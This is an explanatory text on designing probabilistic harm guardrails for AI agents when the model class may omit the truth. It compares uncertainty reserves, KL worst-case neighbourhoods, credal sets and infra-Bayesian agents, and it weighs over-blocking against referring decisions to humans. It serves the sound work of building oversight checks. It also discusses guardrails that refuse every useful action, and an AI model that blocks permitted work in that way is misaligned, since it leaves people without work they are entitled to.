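Two reactors have identical records of low-temperature runs, but one is stable at every temperature and the other runs away above the old limit. If the model class contains only the stable hypothesis, the guardrails for both reactors have the same posterior and estimate a 0.01 probability of harm at a temperature above that limit. The true probability is 0.01 for the stable reactor and 0.90 for the other.

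Any rule that calculates a margin from the posterior gives both reactors the same margin. That margin has to be at least 0.89 to protect the second reactor, and it would have to be 0.99 if the omitted hypothesis predicted certain harm. The only margin that is always large enough raises every estimate to 1 and so blocks every action.

The spread of the posterior doesn't help either, because the posterior can be very narrow even when the model class leaves out the truth. To choose a smaller margin, the team has to assume something about how often its model class is incomplete, or about how far the truth can be from it.

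### Reserving weight for an unknown hypothesis

One such assumption is that an unknown hypothesis deserves some weight $\varepsilon$. If it predicts certain harm, an estimate of $H$ becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,H + \varepsilon.$$

Reserving 5% of the probability for an unknown hypothesis, and assuming that hypothesis makes harm certain, raises an estimate of 0.1% to 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Statisticians call the corresponding set of distributions an $\varepsilon$-contamination class. Watson and Holmes (2014) note in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that analysts usually restrict what the unknown part may contain, to keep the class from becoming too big. If the team can argue that the unknown hypothesis would give the action at most a 20% chance of causing harm, the same reserve raises the estimate to at most about 1.1%.

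If we assume that harm is certain under the hypotheses the reserve covers, a 5% reserve with a 5% threshold would rule out every action, even one with an estimate of zero. The reserve also adds almost the same amount to every action's estimate, so it hardly helps to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

Past outcomes can show whether a reserve is reasonable. A reserve that puts 5% weight on certain harm would predict about 100 harmful outcomes from unknown causes across 2,000 routine actions. If the records contain only one, the reserve is far too large for routine actions. The same records provide little evidence about an action that nobody has tried, so it makes sense to use a small reserve for familiar actions and a larger one for new ones.

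It also matters whether the team reserves the weight before or after seeing the data. In the first reactor example, the data raised the contaminant's weight from 5% to 24%. An unknown hypothesis has no likelihood, so the data can't raise its weight in this way. If the data fit every known hypothesis badly, the team should increase the reserve by hand.

### The worst case in a neighbourhood of the model

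Instead of reserving weight, the team can assume that the truth lies within some distance of the model. Watson and Holmes, building on work in economics and control theory, consider every distribution within a KL divergence of $C$ from the posterior and use the one with the highest expected loss. They show that this worst-case distribution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}}(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,e^{\lambda L_a(\theta)}.$$

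Here $\theta$ is the uncertain quantity, $\pi$ is its distribution under the model, and $L_a(\theta)$ is the loss from action $a$. $\lambda$ grows with $C$, so enlarging the neighbourhood shifts more probability toward high-loss outcomes.

If $\theta$ is simply whether harm occurs, the formula multiplies the odds of harm by $e^\lambda$. Starting from an estimate $p$, the worst-case probability $q$ is the larger solution of

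$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = C.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For $p$ = 0.1% and $C$ = 0.1 nats, $q$ is about 3.7%, so the odds of harm have risen by a factor of 39.

| Original estimate | With 5% reserved for certain harm | Worst case within 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
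| 1.3% (power grid without the relay) | 6.2% | 9.0% |

The neighbourhood distinguishes between actions better than the reserve does, but no radius can raise an estimate of exactly zero.

If $\theta$ is the hypothesis instead of the outcome, the formula only reweights the hypotheses already in the class. In the power grid without the relay, a radius of 0.1 raises the estimate from 1.3% to just 1.5%, and no radius can raise it above 2%. A team that perturbs only the posterior over hypotheses may believe it has covered model error when it hasn't allowed for any hypothesis outside the class.

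Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, raise the related objection that a neighbourhood of fixed radius becomes tiny when there are a lot of data and the posterior is very concentrated. This can give a false impression of robustness even if the model is badly wrong. In the power-grid case, once the weak neighbour's weight has fallen to 0.1%, a radius of 0.1 can raise it only to 3.7%, so the harm estimate barely moves from 1%.

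They also find the radius hard to interpret, and Watson and Holmes agree that choosing it is an open problem. As a rough comparison, a coin that lands heads 72% of the time is 0.1 nats from a fair one. In Watson and Holmes's analysis of breast cancer screening schedules, moving 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability corresponded to about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats. By that measure, a radius of 0.1 and a reserve of 5% are similar in size. Robert and Rousseau would rather set limits on a quantity people understand, or allow only distributions that can predict the actual data. For a harm estimator, the team could check directly how wrong past estimates for similar actions have been.

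A worst-case analysis can also be sensitive to small changes. In a hypothetical decision between a vaccination programme and existing treatment, Watson and Holmes found that existing treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but a greater spread of losses. A very small KL radius was enough to reverse the preference. When they perturbed the model at random instead of in the worst direction, existing treatment remained the more likely choice. They conclude that whether to trust the model in such a case depends on the context.

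### Reasoning with sets of distributions

*Imprecise probability* keeps a set of distributions instead of reducing it to one. The set is often a *credal set*, which is closed and contains every weighted average of its members. A harm estimator of this kind would report a lower and an upper probability. If the original estimate is 0.1% and the predictions of a 5% reserve are completely unknown, the range is about 0.1% to 5.1%.

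A guardrail could accept an action if the upper figure is below the threshold and reject it if the lower figure is above the threshold. If the threshold lies between the two figures, they aren't enough to decide, and the guardrail can refer the decision to a person. A single padded estimate of 5.1% would not show whether the action is probably dangerous or whether little is known about it.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis for judging each option by its worst expected outcome across a set of probability distributions. Watson and Holmes explain that this work was partly a response to the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though no reasonable single prior makes the first bet better.

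*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, extends this approach to agents that learn and plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of combining hypotheses. The agent averages them, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, when there are grounds for assigning probabilities. If there are none, a condition called *Knightian uncertainty*, it keeps all the candidates without weights and plans for the worst case. A hypothesis can therefore be a partial description, such as "The reaction is stable below the old limit, and anything may happen above it", which would be correct for both reactors.

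Updating a set is harder than updating one distribution. Suppose the plan is to raise the reactor's temperature only if a pressure test succeeds, and that two distributions are possible:

| | Chance that the test succeeds | Harm if it succeeds and the agent acts | Harm of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Distribution B | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Before the test, the worst case for the plan is 9%. If the test succeeds and the agent updates each distribution separately, the worst case rises to 50%. An agent with a limit of 10% would then abandon a plan it had accepted, although nothing unexpected had happened. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by weighting each distribution by the probability it gave the test result. It also adds an offset for the value of the outcomes that did not occur, which is zero here if we count only harm. After the test, the agent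 is still comparing 5% with 9%, up to a common rescaling, so it keeps the plan.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best policy, was lower than that of classical agents. One would expect the method to improve this quantity, and the problems were far smaller than a power grid. Someone also has to decide which hypotheses go into the set. If the only hypothesis is that the reaction is stable at every temperature, planning for the worst case gives no protection against a runaway.

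### What margins cost

Margins wide enough to cover unknown hypotheses can block most useful actions. For the power grid without the relay, the neighbourhood needs a radius of about 1.9 nats to include the true harm probability of 60%. The same radius would raise a harm estimate of 0.01% to about 27%. Extreme caution had a similar effect in the bandit experiment.

Long deployments make the problem worse, because the risks of separate actions add up. Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a total risk allowance among the answers, with either a fixed limit for each or a running budget. If an agent takes 100 actions and the total harm probability must stay below 5%, an equal division allows 0.05% for each action, so a predictor whose estimates may be off by 1 percentage point could not approve any of them.

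Blocking an action can itself cause harm. The 2026 proposal assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, refusing to vent gas near a school could cause harm if the tank might burst. In such cases, the guardrail should estimate the harm of both options and apply the same kind of margin to each. To do this, Watson and Holmes suggest finding the distribution that makes the proposed action look worst relative to the alternative, rather than a separate worst case for each action. Venting and waiting are then compared under the same distribution.

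### Abstaining, asking and accepting the risk

The case for abstaining is strongest when the potential harm is irreversible and waiting does little harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining in safety-critical settings when uncertainty is large. For example, a maintenance job that might cause a regional blackout, which can't be undone, can usually wait until next week. The argument weakens if nobody uses the delay to learn anything, because the same query will get the same answer next week.

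Asking a human is useful if they can check something outside the model. A technician who inspects the relay may discover the missing hypothesis, but a manager who sees only the 1.3% estimate has no more information than the guardrail. In the grid example without the relay, suppose the losses are 100 units for a blackout, 5 for postponing the job and 1 for an inspection. Suppose also that the inspection provides no information about the known hypotheses, and that the operator postpones the job if the inspection finds a new danger.

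| Decision | Expected cost if the model class is complete | Expected cost with 5% reserved for certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the line now | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Postpone | 5 | 5 |
| Inspect first, finding every unknown danger | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Inspect first, finding half of them | 2.3 | 4.8 |

If the operator trusts the model class completely, switching off the line now is the best option. With the reserve, inspecting first is better than postponing if the technician would find at least about 47% of the unknown dangers. If a guardrail sends hundreds of cases a day to one engineer, the engineer will have less time for each and probably miss more dangers, so the inspections may stop being worthwhile.

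Accepting the risk can be reasonable, for example when the harm is small and reversible or when waiting is more dangerous than acting. Anything useful also carries some risk from causes nobody has thought of, so a guardrail that refused all such risk would block every useful action. But "we accepted the residual risk" can become an excuse for not looking for missing hypotheses. Jewson notes that formal analyses of how conclusions change with the model are rare, so a team can't assume one already exists. It should record the reserve or radius it assumed, why it chose that value, and the value at which its decision would change. For the estimate of 0.1% and a threshold of 5%, the decision would change at a reserve of 4.9%.
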